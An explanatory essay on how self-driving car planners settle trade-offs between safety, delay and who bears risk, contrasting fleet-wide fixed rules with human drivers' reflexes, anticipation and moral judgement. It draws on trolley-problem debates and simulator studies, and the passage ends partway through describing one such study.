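# Fixed trade-off rules in self-driving cars and the judgement of human drivers

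## What a driving planner decides

A self-driving car is a car whose software steers, brakes, accelerates and monitors the road in place of a human driver. One of its programs, the planner, chooses the car's path and speed for the next few seconds. It should choose them so that the car injures nobody, obeys traffic law, gets its passengers to their destination in reasonable time and leaves room for everyone else on the road. These aims often conflict, in quiet traffic as well as in emergencies. A human driver settles each conflict as it arises, from experience and often in a fraction of a second, whereas a planner uses a method that its developers fixed beforehand and that is the same in every car with that software.

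Much of what companies sell as "self-driving" is driver assistance. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, points out that driver assistance still needs an attentive person behind the wheel. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a widely used engineering standard, grades automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Levels 1 and 2, a human supervises and does part of the driving. At Level 3, the software does all the driving, but a human must be ready to take over. At Levels 4 and 5, the software must also be able to bring the car to a safe stop when something fails, so the car can travel without a driver.

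Today's driverless passenger vehicles are robotaxis. Waymo's were open to the public in 14 US cities by September 2026 (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month, according to the regulator's data in Hubbard's *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026).

### From sensors to steering

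Suppose a self-driving car comes up behind a cyclist on a two-lane road, with an oncoming car in view. Information passes from the sensors to the wheels in four stages, which are called perception, prediction, planning and control in the documentation for Apollo, an open-source driving system started by the Chinese company Baidu.

Perception turns raw measurements into a description of the scene. Cameras pick up colours and lettering, lidar measures shape and distance with laser pulses, and radar tracks speed and works in heavy rain and fog. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues for combining all three because no single sensor gives the whole picture. The software uses the combined data to identify a cyclist ahead and a car approaching in the other lane, and to give each a position and a speed.

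Prediction estimates where those two will go next. It has to allow for more than one possibility, because the cyclist may ride straight on, swing out round a drain cover or stop. Waymo says its software predicts many possible paths for each road user, with different expectations for a cyclist, a pedestrian and a car.

The planner uses these predictions and many other inputs. Autoware's *Planning component design*, the documentation of another open-source system, lists a map with lane shapes and traffic rules, the state of each traffic light, the car's own position and speed, and a grid that marks the areas hidden from the sensors. The planner outputs a trajectory, which the control system turns into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes.

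*A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) describes a common division of planning into three layers. Route planning finds the roads to the destination, behaviour planning decides whether to follow, change lanes or yield, and trajectory planning works out the exact movement. Route planning is the easy part because it does not depend on what other road users do from moment to moment. The conflicts between aims arise in the other two layers. According to the review, trajectory planning has to avoid both collisions and the loss of mobility that comes from yielding too much. A planner that stayed behind every cyclist for as long as there was any doubt would yield too much.

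Some developers now train a single model to do much of this work. Such a planner learns its behaviour from driving data or rewards instead of following hand-written rules, but it still produces trajectories, which other software may check. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a trained model that generates trajectories and a separate onboard layer that verifies them. Waymo explained in 2026 that this layer tests every proposed trajectory against physical constraints and traffic laws, and acts as a backstop if one breaks a limit or risks a collision.

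### Comparing trajectories

A trajectory is a candidate path together with the car's speeds along it. In Autoware, the trajectory sent to the control software usually covers ten seconds, with about a hundred points spaced a tenth of a second apart. Each point gives the position and speed the car should have at that moment.

An older research planner, from *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), generates its candidates by combining three accelerations (braking, holding speed or speeding up gently) with five rates of turn, which gives 15 options at each step. It looks two seconds ahead in four steps. The first step repeats the command already under way, to leave time for the computation, so the other three steps give 15 × 15 × 15, or 3,375, candidates. The planner scores each candidate using the predicted movements of everyone nearby and picks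 the one with the lowest score. Each score takes about a millisecond to compute, and an 18-core computer, working on many at once, scores the whole set in less than a quarter of a second.

Recent learned planners compare far fewer candidates, because training has already taught them to propose plausible driving. *PlanWAM* (2026), a research system, refines 64. For each, it predicts, among other things, whether the car will avoid a collision, stay on the drivable surface, leave enough time before any possible impact, make progress and ride comfortably. A fixed formula then combines these predictions into one score. *DriveAnchor* (2026) describes a learned planner running on thousands of vehicles in dozens of cities. The planner generates six candidates, and a selector with hand-written rules chooses among them.

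A planner has to choose one candidate, whether it compares six or 3,375. In Autoware's newest design, a safety gate first removes unacceptable candidates, and ranking software then gives each remaining one a single number based on safety, comfort and efficiency. To combine those three into one number, somebody has to decide how much comfort or time a given amount of safety is worth.

A trade-off rule is any fixed way of settling such conflicts between aims. It can be a weight, which is a number that sets how much one aim counts against the others, or a priority, which puts one aim ahead of another regardless of the amounts involved. It can also be a limit that no trajectory may cross, or an unwritten tendency that a learned planner acquired in training, which developers may discover only by watching the car drive.

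The planner applies its trade-off rule repeatedly. Every 100 milliseconds, Autoware's *Trajectory Selector* gathers the current candidate trajectories, discards the stale ones and checks the rest against safety and traffic rules. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 1.4 metres between rounds, so it follows only the beginning of each plan before a newer one can replace it.

Successive plans are often nearly the same. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) examines FrenetiX, a planner that computes a new trajectory in every control cycle even when the old one would do. The paper's testing tool counts a change of plan only when two successive trajectories differ by more than a set distance. Behind the cyclist, such a change might come when the car has started to pull out and the oncoming car turns out to be faster than predicted. The planner would then choose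 to drop back at the next comparison. It decides whether to overtake through a long series of comparisons under the same rule, not at a single instant.

### The conditions a planner is built for

Developers build and test a planner for an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and places in which the system is meant to drive. SAE International's examples include a vehicle confined to one military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles an hour, and a motorway system for slow traffic, fair weather and clear lane markings. The edge of a domain can be unclear in practice. If the lane lines fade for a short stretch, a system that depends on them may continue by using its map or following the vehicle in front, and only a longer gap counts as leaving the domain.

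When a self-driving car cannot safely go on, it is meant to reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable state, usually a stop, that lowers the risk of a crash. FAME's *Minimal risk condition (MRC)* (2023), an entry in a European glossary of automated driving, lists mechanical breakdown, failure of the driving system and departure from the operational design domain among the possible reasons. The definition does not specify where the car should stop. Guidance for a United Nations regulation, as summarised by the tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, gives as examples stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the motorway and driving to the nearest parking spot. Choosing among these also involves a trade-off, because they affect the people behind very differently. A car that stops in its lane may be safe for its own passengers but block an ambulance.

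A remote assistant can sometimes help a driverless car to continue. In one of SAE International's examples, a car stops for an object that seems too large to drive over. The assistant looks through the car's cameras, recognises an empty bag and instructs the car to proceed, but the software still does the driving. Remote assistance takes longer than the tenth of a second between two rounds of planning, so in ordinary traffic the planner's own rule determines what the car does.

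All vehicles that run the same release of the driving software, here called a fleet, share that rule. Given the same inputs, two cars in a fleet will rank the same trajectories in essentially the same way, even if they are in different cities and have different passengers.

### The cyclist and the oncoming car

The car behind the cyclist can wait until the road is clear, pass wide by crossing the centre line, or squeeze past within its own lane. The figures in the table are invented for illustration. They give expected injuries per million manoeuvres for each person involved, and the delay for one manoeuvre.

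| Option | Cyclist | Occupant | Oncoming driver | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting behind | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 20 seconds |
| Passing wide over the centre line | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 seconds |
| Passing close within the lane | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0 | none |

All these risks are small. A figure of 2.0 per million means one injured cyclist in every 500,000 close passes. No crash is imminent when the planner chooses, and whichever option it takes, almost certainly nobody will be hurt. But the options distribute risk and time differently, and none is best for everyone.

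Waiting is safest for the cyclist and delays the occupant by 20 seconds. Passing close causes no delay and keeps the two people in cars as safe as waiting does, but it multiplies the cyclist's risk by twenty. Passing wide removes most of that extra risk but shifts some of the danger to the occupant and to the oncoming driver, who gains nothing from the manoeuvre.

Adding up the injuries and choosing the option with the lowest total is itself a trade-off rule, and a fairly strong one, because it counts an injury to each of the three people equally and gives delay no weight. The totals per million manoeuvres are 0.2 for waiting, 1.3 for passing wide and 2.1 for passing close, so a planner that followed this rule would always wait. Compared with passing wide, waiting would prevent 1.1 injuries and take up 5,000 hours of people's time, not counting the drivers queuing behind.

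Many people would accept that trade-off for this manoeuvre, but they could hardly accept the principle everywhere. The philosopher Himmelreich points out in *Why mundane situations are more complex for self-driving cars* (2018) that a car moving faster than walking pace cannot be sure of avoiding a child who runs into the road at the last second. Keeping traffic to walking pace would be safer, but it would defeat the purpose of having cars. Any planner that lets a car travel at a useful speed therefore gives some value to getting there, whether or not its developers put a figure on it.

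Public discussion of self-driving cars has tended to start from trolley cases, which are thought experiments with two harmful options whose outcomes are certain. In the usual version, a runaway trolley will hit either five people or one. The planner behind the cyclist has many options, can estimate only the probabilities of their outcomes, and can revise its choice a tenth of a second later. Himmelreich considers extreme cases a distraction from the harder questions at crosswalks, turns and intersections, where much of the difficulty is uncertainty about the consequences. The related paper *Never Mind the Trolley* argues that everyday situations matter partly because they require such specific answers. A driving instructor can tell a learner to give cyclists plenty of room, but a trajectory specifies an exact distance from the cyclist and an exact speed, whether a developer chose those figures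 or training produced them.

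## Why a fleet's driving choices work as policy

A driving instructor's advice about cyclists reaches only one learner. When developers change the distance that a planner keeps from cyclists, every car in the fleet changes with it. "Algorithms become policy," as Himmelreich puts it. The argument behind that phrase has five steps:

1. A planner has to do something specific in every situation that the car meets.
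2. Every car in a fleet runs the same planner.
3. A situation that one driver will probably never meet is almost certain to occur somewhere once the fleet has driven far enough.
4. Developers settle the planner's response beforehand, when they have time to think and to consult others.
5. A choice that someone makes beforehand, for many cases and many people, resembles a policy, so whoever makes it owes the people affected a public justification.

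The claim about justification is a moral one, and its force depends on how far the factual claims hold.

### A specific response to every situation

Himmelreich joined Stanford's Center for Automotive Research expecting to discuss whose life a car should save, but was surprised that lab meetings were about how a car should approach a crosswalk. Even for a crosswalk, a planner needs exact figures, such as how likely a pedestrian must be to step out for the car to slow down. Himmelreich links this difficulty to Moravec's paradox, the observation that many things people find easy, such as recognising a face or riding a bicycle, are hard for machines.

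In *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, Bracanović recommends that cars have no programmed rule for choosing one human life over another in crashes where they can save one person only at another's expense. Nyholm and Smids (2016), in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, reject leaving such cases unprogrammed. They argue that developers who do so knowingly give up a responsibility to try to control what happens in traffic.

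If nobody has considered a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van, the car will still brake, swerve or carry on, depending on rules that developers wrote for other purposes. The obvious default is to brake hard and stay in the lane. In *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (2023), Nyholm recounts the philosopher Rebecca Davnall's argument that this is always the safest response when the car is working normally and somebody is within its braking distance. Davnall may be right, but braking in the lane distributes risk just as swerving does, because it leaves the risk with whoever is in front and spares the people on the pavement.

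Bracanović could accept all of that, because the objection is to a program that compares people and picks a victim, and a car that brakes for everyone does not compare them. Developers can therefore avoid ranking people, though they must still make the car do something. Not ranking people is little help when the car is behind the cyclist, where there is no emergency. The planner still has to choose a gap, and every gap divides risk and time between the cyclist and others.

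Developers can also let the system learn the figure in training. Himmelreich replies that engineers would still be making wide-ranging decisions about safety and mobility, and that human driving is a poor model. Researchers in Portland found that twice as many cars passed black pedestrians waiting to cross as passed white pedestrians, and that black pedestrians waited a third longer. A planner that copied those drivers would spread the habit of some people to every car in the fleet.

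### From one pass to a million a day

Suppose a fleet meets a cyclist a million times a day, with the same invented risks as before. The expected number of injuries per million manoeuvres is then also the expected number per day.

| Option | Cyclists | Occupants | Oncoming drivers | Total injuries a day | Total delay a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting behind | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 5,556 hours |
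| Passing wide | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 556 hours |
| Passing close | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0 | 2.1 | none |

If a software update moved the fleet from the wide pass to the close one, expected injuries would rise from 1.3 to 2.1 a day, or about 290 more a year. Injuries to cyclists would rise from 0.3 to 2.0 a day, or about 620 more a year, while injuries to occupants and oncoming drivers would fall by about 330 a year. The occupants would save 556 hours a day.

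The same change of habit in a human driver who passes two cyclists a day would cause one additional injury in about 1,700 years, so the driver could never learn from experience that the new habit was worse. A fleet's developers could probably see the difference in its injury records within a month or two, and they would have the power to change the behaviour.

A million encounters a day is a large number for a present-day fleet. Himmelreich's claim about scale concerns a future in which all cars drive themselves. Waymo's California customers took about 51,000 driverless rides a day in September 2026. If each ride included one encounter with a cyclist, the change would add about 15 injuries a year there. The effect shrinks with the fleet, but it is still far larger than one driver could cause by changing how they drive.

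The uniformity has limits too. Different companies write different planners, and one company may have several releases on the road at once. Cars that share a rule settle conflicts between aims in the same way, but their actions can still differ with the situation. One car may wait on a narrow bend while another passes on an open straight.

A million human drivers who passed cyclists closely would injure as many people as the fleet. The difference is that one team can decide how every car in a fleet drives, so it makes sense to ask that team for its reasons. Because the cars all drive the same way, an error can also appear in every car at once. Multiplying the risk per pass by the number of passes assumes that nobody reacts. Cyclists who came to expect close passes might ride further out from the kerb or stop cycling on the road, which would change the risk per pass.

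Adding injuries together hides who bears them. Koopman and Widen, in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, warn against transferring risk from one group to another even when the total falls. In the cyclist example, wide passes on a faster road might cause 1.5 injuries a day to occupants, 1.5 to oncoming drivers and still 0.3 to cyclists. The total would be 3.3, against 2.1 for close passes. Waiting would still be the safest option, but if the fleet switched from wide passes to close ones, the total would fall while injuries to cyclists rose from 0.3 to 2.0 a day.

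The transport engineer Noah Goodall finds a similar transfer of risk in a patented method for positioning a car within its lane. A car travelling between a large truck and a small car moves away from the truck, presumably because hitting the truck would be worse. Over millions of miles, truck drivers would have slightly fewer crashes and drivers of small cars slightly more, without any of them having agreed to the change.

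### Rare situations and long distances

If a kind of situation arises independently at an average rate of r per mile, the chance of meeting it at least once in m miles is 1 − e^(−rm). Somebody who drives 10,000 miles a year for 50 years has about a 1% chance of meeting a situation that arises on average once in 50 million miles. Waymo's cars had driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver by 2026. Over 200 million miles, the expected number of encounters is four, and the chance of at least one is about 98%. The developers of a fleet can therefore hardly justify ignoring such a situation, even though an individual driver can reasonably never think about it.

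This reasoning applies to kinds of situation, because no exact combination of people, speeds and road surface will occur twice. Developers must therefore decide which differences matter enough to call for a separate response. The situation must also be possible, however far the fleet drives. Himmelreich doubts that a car can be in a trolley case at all, an argument Keeling sets out in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (2019). According to this argument, a car moving slowly enough to make a meaningful choice is unlikely to face a trolley case, while one moving fast enough to face it probably lacks the control to choose who gets hurt.

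A fleet also accumulates its miles over many software releases. Developers may change the rule after the first encounter, so the same rule may not apply in all four encounters. The ability to revise the rule makes the choice less permanent but gives developers more responsibility for it, because once they have seen what the planner does in a given kind of situation, keeping the rule is as deliberate as changing it.

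### Planning ahead and the trolley cases

Nyholm and Smids imagine a heavy truck that leaves its lane and heads straight for a self-driving car with five passengers. The car can avoid the truck only by swerving onto the pavement, where an elderly pedestrian is walking. They argue that developers who prepare for this situation are in a different position from the person at the switch in a trolley case, although the two cases look very similar.

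A person in a trolley case must act at once, alone and with only a few facts. Engineers, lawyers, manufacturers, ethicists and ordinary citizens can plan a self-driving car's response together in advance, taking into account anything they think relevant. A human driver in a sudden emergency is therefore closer to the trolley case than the programmer is. Nyholm and Smids allow that different moral principles may suit the driver and the programmer. Minimising expected deaths can seem a reasonable aim for people planning ahead, but a harsh standard for judging what a frightened driver did in half a second.

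Philosophers also tell their students to set blame aside in trolley cases, but questions of blame are unavoidable after a real crash. According to Nyholm's later review, the philosophers Antti Kauppinen and Frances Kamm add that road users may differ in how much they contributed to the danger. It can seem fair for a reckless driver to bear more of the risk than someone who took every precaution, whereas the people on the trolley tracks are all equally innocent.

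The outcome of a crash is also uncertain, because the self-driving car can only estimate the truck's weight, whether its driver will brake at the last moment, how slippery the road is and whether the pedestrian will jump clear. Many people would object to the swerve if it were certain to kill the pedestrian, but Nyholm and Smids expect many to accept it if the chance of killing him were 1%. Trolley cases give no practice in making such judgements because their outcomes are certain.

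Goodall reached similar conclusions in the same year. Critics object that trolley cases offer only two options, fix the outcomes in advance, assume perfect knowledge and are extremely unlikely. Goodall thinks these objections are largely fair, and worries that people who have heard only of trolley cases will dismiss the whole subject. Goodall instead proposes risk management, in which developers multiply the severity of each possible outcome by its probability and compare the totals. But Goodall still finds trolley cases useful as tests. Suppose a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. A planner that minimised total harm would always hit the one with the helmet. That seems unfair to the more careful rider, so the example reveals a fault in the rule even if the situation never occurs.

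Keeling bases a general defence on this kind of use. Physicists learn about real gases from the ideal gas law, although no ideal gas exists, and philosophers can likewise use simplified cases to learn which features of an action matter morally. In one of Keeling's examples, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd of pedestrians. The pedestrians will die if the car brakes, but it can save them by accelerating into the motorcyclist, who will then die. If only the amount of harm mattered, the car would have to hit the motorcyclist. Keeling thinks braking is permissible, so something else must matter too, perhaps the difference between doing harm and allowing it.

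Keeling's answer to the objection about uncertainty relies on expected utility, a standard way of evaluating risky choices. The car should choose the action with the highest value of

Σ cr(ωᵢ) · u(xᵢ)

where cr(ωᵢ) is the car's confidence that the world is in state i (the pedestrian steps out, for example), and u(xᵢ) is the moral value of what the action would then lead to. Trolley cases help to settle u, and the probabilities enter separately. There is no point in calculating expected utility, Keeling argues, before deciding what utility is.

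The separation may not be as clean as that. Nyholm and Smids ask why it might be wrong to impose a risk on somebody even when no harm follows. Keeling can include such wrongs in u, because outcomes in the model include facts about what kind of action the car performed. But we cannot learn how much weight the mere imposition of a risk deserves from cases in which every outcome is certain. For the car behind the cyclist, a trolley case might support the view that endangering an oncoming driver who gains nothing counts against the wide pass, but it could not be used to work out how heavily to count a risk of 0.5 in a million.

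Himmelreich also objects that trolley cases suit planners with explicit rules, while engineers increasingly use trained planners. Keeling concedes that this objection is decisive against philosophers who feed trolley cases into crash algorithms. Philosophers could still use the cases to work out what makes an action right, then bring the results to engineers as one consideration among several.

An imagined case's lack of realism is, by itself, a weak reason to dismiss it. *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* likewise argues that a sceptic must identify a difference that blocks the inference from the imagined case to real driving. Uncertainty blocks that inference when developers need a number, but much less so when they need to know whether a consideration, such as who created the danger, should count at all.

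### A moral question and a political one

Himmelreich also objects that trolley cases are about what one individual should do, whereas the design of traffic concerns everyone in a city or society and so needs an answer that people with different values can agree on. Keeling agrees that a successful answer must be broadly accepted, but denies that this is enough, because a majority can choose an immoral rule. Moral argument need not prevent agreement, since laws against theft and murder rest partly on moral reasons and have very wide support.

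Rodríguez-Alcázar, Bermejo-Luque and Molina-Pérez, in *Do Automated Vehicles Face Moral Dilemmas?*, criticise Himmelreich for still treating the subject as ethics. They separate "What shall I do?" from "What shall we do?" Whether a passenger who is late for a meeting should pay to override a safety feature is a moral question for that passenger. Whether passengers should be able to do so is a political question, which a community answers by considering its goals and its means of achieving them. They add that people can still assess a political answer morally. That matters to cyclists, who are a minority on most roads and could easily lose a vote about passing distances.

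On either view, developers cannot justify the close pass just by saying that they personally think it right. Manufacturers also make uniform choices about brakes and bumpers, and governments regulate those choices because they affect strangers. People have the strongest claim to a justification when a rule puts them at risk though they neither chose the product nor benefit from it, and when the developers had a workable alternative. Both conditions hold for the cyclist. A rule about how firmly the car brakes at an empty junction, which affects little besides the occupants' comfort, meets neither condition and needs much less public discussion.

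### Who should set the rule

If nobody else sets the trade-off rule, the maker does. According to Goodall's 2017 slides, *Risk Management*, the US road safety regulator asked developers to consider ethics in its 2016 guidelines but dropped the request in 2017, leaving any specific standards to industry. The maker understands the planner best and can revise it fastest, but it also has a commercial reason to favour its customers over everyone else. Nyholm reports that the Mercedes representative Christoph von Hugo, when asked about accidents at the 2016 Paris motor show, said the company's cars would always prioritise their owners.

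The philosopher Jason Millar would let owners choose through a personal ethics setting. This would respect individual autonomy and break up the uniformity that makes a fleet's choices resemble policy. Nyholm and Smids object that society would still have to decide collectively to let owners choose, and that cars with different settings would be harder to coordinate and therefore less safe. Owners might also put themselves first. In a poll Bracanović cites, 64% of participants said they would sacrifice a child to save themselves. The owner of a robotaxi is usually a company, so a personal setting would have to pass to the passenger for each ride, and the cyclist outside would still have no say.

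Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue that all cars should have the same mandatory setting, "Minimize the harm for all people affected!" They reason that personal settings would create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by acting selfishly but everyone is worse off when all do so. As an invented example, suppose that in certain rare emergencies either one occupant or two people outside the car die, and that everybody is equally likely to be in any of the three positions. Each person is then endangered outside a car twice as often as inside one. The table gives one owner's risk of death, where 1 is the risk of being the occupant in such an emergency.

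| This owner's setting | All others protect the greater number | All others protect their occupants |
|---|---|---|
| Protects the greater number | 1 | 3 |
| Protects its occupant | 0 | 2 |

Each owner is safer by one unit with the selfish setting, whatever the others choose. If all owners choose it, everyone's risk is 2, but it would be 1 if all had protected the greater number. Requiring all owners to protect the greater number keeps the risk at 1.

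Surveys give some support to this account of people's motives. In six online studies by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, presented in Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot*, participants approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers for the greater good. But the researchers concluded that people have a personal incentive to ride in cars that protect them no matter what. People may be less selfish when the choice involves risks instead of certain death. Participants in a study by Krügel were willing to accept some risk themselves to benefit other road users.

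The argument also depends on everyone having the same chance of being in each position, which is not the case on ordinary roads. Someone who never cycles is not at risk from close passes and saves a little time by making them, so a common rule on passing distance is not in that person's interest. The case for such a rule has to rest on fairness to cyclists.

Bracanović objects to a mandatory setting because the state would take a life-and-death decision away from the individual and would use some people merely as means to save others. Germany's Ethics Commission on automated driving partly shares this objection. Bracanović argues that a majority vote would not make such a setting right, and that even people who care only about consequences should hesitate, because the public could become lastingly afraid if people knew that any car might sacrifice them.

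These objections are serious for a rule that selects victims in a crash, but much weaker for a legal minimum passing distance, which selects nobody and resembles a speed limit. For everyday driving, it is probably better for public authorities to limit the risk that a car may impose on people outside it, for makers to design planners that stay within that limit, and for passengers to choose only what affects themselves. If a compulsory rule made all planners drive in exactly the same way, nobody could compare their injury records to see which one drives better.

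## How human drivers judge

People who say that drivers settle conflicts on the road by intuition may mean reflex, anticipation or moral opinion. A reflex is the sudden braking or swerving that follows a sudden danger. Anticipation is a trained sense of what other road users are about to do, which lets a driver slow down before there is any danger. A moral opinion is the view a driver would give, when not driving, about who ought to bear a risk. Someone can be good at one of these and bad at another, so quick reflexes are not evidence of sound moral opinions.

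### Reflexes in an emergency

A common rule of thumb is that drivers take about 1.5 seconds to respond to a hazard, but the actual time depends heavily on the situation. On average, the time drivers take to respond to hard braking by the car ahead rises fairly steadily with the gap between the cars.

*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) uses surprise to explain when drivers change their plans. Drivers normally assume that others will stay in their lanes and give way when they should, because nobody could drive at a useful speed while preparing for every possible swerve. When something contradicts that assumption, evidence against the current plan builds up, and the driver looks for a new plan only once the evidence passes a threshold. It builds up quickly when a car brakes hard a short way ahead, and slowly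 when one brakes gently in the distance. Brake lights in a queue at a red light may call for no emergency response, because the driver expected them.

The researchers, from Delft University of Technology and Waymo, built this account into a simulated driver. In one run it travels at 54 kilometres an hour, 1.5 seconds behind a car that suddenly brakes. It takes 0.6 seconds to detect the braking, because people cannot see that a gap is closing until the car ahead appears to grow fast enough. The surprise takes another 0.6 seconds to reach the threshold, and moving a foot between the pedals takes 0.2. The simulated driver's car therefore covers 21 metres in the 1.4 seconds before it begins to slow. The model reproduces published averages well, but the researchers tuned it by hand to fit human data, so the three stages are only a plausible explanation of the delay. Nobody has measured them separately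 in human drivers.

Whether drivers brake or steer also depends on the situation. In a simulator study at the University of Leeds, which Schumann and colleagues used to test their model, an oncoming car unexpectedly steered towards the participant's lane. About 21 people faced each of three versions. When the car cut across at a steep angle, most participants escaped by steering towards the opposite lane. When it only partly entered their lane, they typically steered towards the shoulder. When it came almost straight at them, most crashed.

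Because the time available was the same in all three versions, the Leeds researchers attribute the crashes to participants' uncertainty about where the other car would go, which left no escape route looking safe. Participants were also slow to react, typically taking 3.5 to 4.5 seconds after the other car began to turn in. Limited thinking time may have contributed. When Schumann and colleagues let their simulated driver consider ten times as many plans, its collision rate in the hardest version fell from 82% to 52%. It still crashed that often because more planning did not reveal what the other driver would do.

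Drivers sometimes choose to steer when braking could not prevent a collision. *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches to an Emergency Obstacle* (2021) describes a 1995 simulator experiment by Adams, Flannagan and Sivak in which a rock appeared 49 metres ahead of a car travelling at 89 kilometres an hour. Among participants who had no warning, steering alone was the most common response. Steering and braking together avoided the rock most often, and braking alone never did. At that speed a car needs roughly 38 metres to stop under hard braking and travels another 25 metres for every second before the driver brakes, so a driver who braked in the lane would have hit the rock, though more slowly. The experimenters warned that the rock was small, the simulator was not very realistic and the next lane was empty, all of which made steering more attractive than it often is on a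 real road.

### Anticipation in ordinary driving

Experienced drivers avoid most emergencies by acting early. To do this they rely on what researchers and driving instructors call hazard perception, the skill of noticing that a situation may turn dangerous while there is still plenty of time to respond. A driver behind a cyclist might see a drain cover ahead, or see the cyclist glance over a shoulder or wobble on a climb, and hang back. If the cyclist then swings out, the driver is prepared and doesn't need to make an emergency response.

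People can learn to expect a particular danger quickly. In a simulator study in Guelph, Canada, 52 participants approached a green light while another car turned right on red into their lane without giving way. Each participant met such a situation three times. Response times and collision rates changed so much with repetition that Schumann and colleagues used only the first encounter to compare their model with human drivers.

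Anticipation can also be wrong, and psychologists have disagreed about how far to trust it. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgement, while Gary Klein had studied experts, such as fire commanders, who made good decisions without comparing options. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) tried to find out when each of them was right. They agreed that intuition can be trusted only if the environment is regular enough to predict and the person has had an adequate chance to learn its regularities. Confidence is not a reliable sign of accuracy. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a similar consensus in the wider field that decision-making expertise exists but develops only under specifiable conditions.

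Much of daily driving meets both conditions. Cars slow down in much the same way each time, traffic lights change in a fixed order, and most people keep to their lanes. Feedback is also quick, since a driver who brakes too late feels the seat belt tighten, and one who misjudges a gap at a junction hears a horn. After thousands of repetitions, a driver's sense of whether a gap is big enough deserves a good deal of trust.

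The same driver's sense of how much room to give a cyclist deserves less trust. Bicycles move in fairly predictable ways, but drivers get almost no useful feedback about risk. In the earlier example, a driver who switched to close passes would almost certainly never see the extra injuries, and every pass would seem to confirm that close passing is safe and saves time. The cyclist may be badly frightened, but the driver is already down the road and unlikely to notice. Experience therefore teaches drivers how to carry out a manoeuvre much better than it teaches them how much risk they impose on others, and a trade-off rule has to set that level of risk.

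Fatal dilemmas meet neither condition. Hardly anybody faces one, let alone enough to learn from. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) add in *The Moral Machine experiment* that drivers who die in a crash cannot report whether they faced a dilemma, and that survivors may not have realised they were in one.

Experience of other emergencies does not seem to change people's moral choices. Pucci and Gagliardi (2025), in *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, review 29 papers, including an experiment with 60 people that compared professionals such as paramedics and fire service commanders with untrained participants. Each participant stood on a virtual footbridge and could save five people from a runaway trolley by pushing one person into its path. The professionals had steadier heart rates and felt less regret after pushing, apparently because of their training. But they pushed about as often as the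 untrained participants.

### Dilemmas in simulators

Researchers cannot put people into real fatal dilemmas, so they use driving simulators and virtual reality. In *First Person Trolley Problem*, Frison, Wintersberger and Riener (2016) had 40 participants choose repeatedly between swerving, which would kill other people, and staying on course, which would endanger themselves. The researchers varied the number, age and character of the people at risk, and told participants their own chance of survival.

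According to Pucci and Gagliardi, participants became more willing to risk their own lives as their chance of survival rose, and even a 25% chance made a significant difference. Even when they were certain to die, they refused to kill others in slightly more than half of the scenarios. When children were in danger, only about one participant in five chose to save themselves. In the poll mentioned earlier, by contrast, 64% said they would sacrifice a child to save themselves. The simulator may have made the child harder to ignore, or participants may have been more generous because their own deaths were virtual. Nobody knows which result is closer to what drivers would do on a real road.

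Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017), in *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, looked more closely at how the time available affects drivers' decisions. Their 105 participants sat in a virtual car on a two-lane suburban road and chose a lane with the arrow keys. Each lane had a different obstacle, except that sometimes one lane was empty. The 17 obstacles included objects, animals, people and groups. Each person completed nine trials with four seconds to decide and nine with one second.

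The researchers then gave each obstacle a single number, v, for how strongly people tended to save it. In simplified form, leaving out any preference for a lane, the model's probability that somebody would save A and hit B was

1 / (1 + e^(−(v_A − v_B)))

When drivers had four seconds to decide, the value was 2.76 for a boy and 2.12 for a man. The difference of 0.64 gives the boy a 65% chance of being the one saved, compared with 50% if the values were equal.

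| Measure | Four seconds | One second |
|---|---|---|
| Hit the only obstacle although the other lane was empty | 2.8% | 12.0% |
| Choices that the model predicted correctly | 91.6% | 80.8% |
| Tendency to stay in the starting lane | Slight | None found |

Errors rose about fourfold under time pressure, and the differences between the values of obstacles shrank. Participants did not stay in their starting lane more often, which they would have done if they had frozen. They seem to have switched lanes by mistake about as often as they stayed by mistake. Time pressure therefore made their choices noisier, with no clear sign that it changed their values.

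Sütfeld and colleagues take this loss of consistency as an argument for letting algorithms decide. This is a reasonable argument against relying on a rushed driver, but it does not justify copying the experiment's numbers into a car. A simpler model that treated all single people alike predicted the four-second choices almost as well, at 91.2%. Much of the model's success came from easy comparisons, such as a person against an object, so the experiment gives little support for ranking one person above another.

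Steering a car adds further difficulties. Samuel, Yahoodik and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical decision making behind the wheel*, put 32 drivers in a full-size simulator at 45 miles an hour. Fog hid a crosswalk until two seconds before impact, and just beforehand the screens had repeatedly gone black to imitate a driver glancing at something inside the car. Five pedestrians then appeared in front of the car. The other side had one pedestrian for 16 of the drivers and was empty for the other 16.

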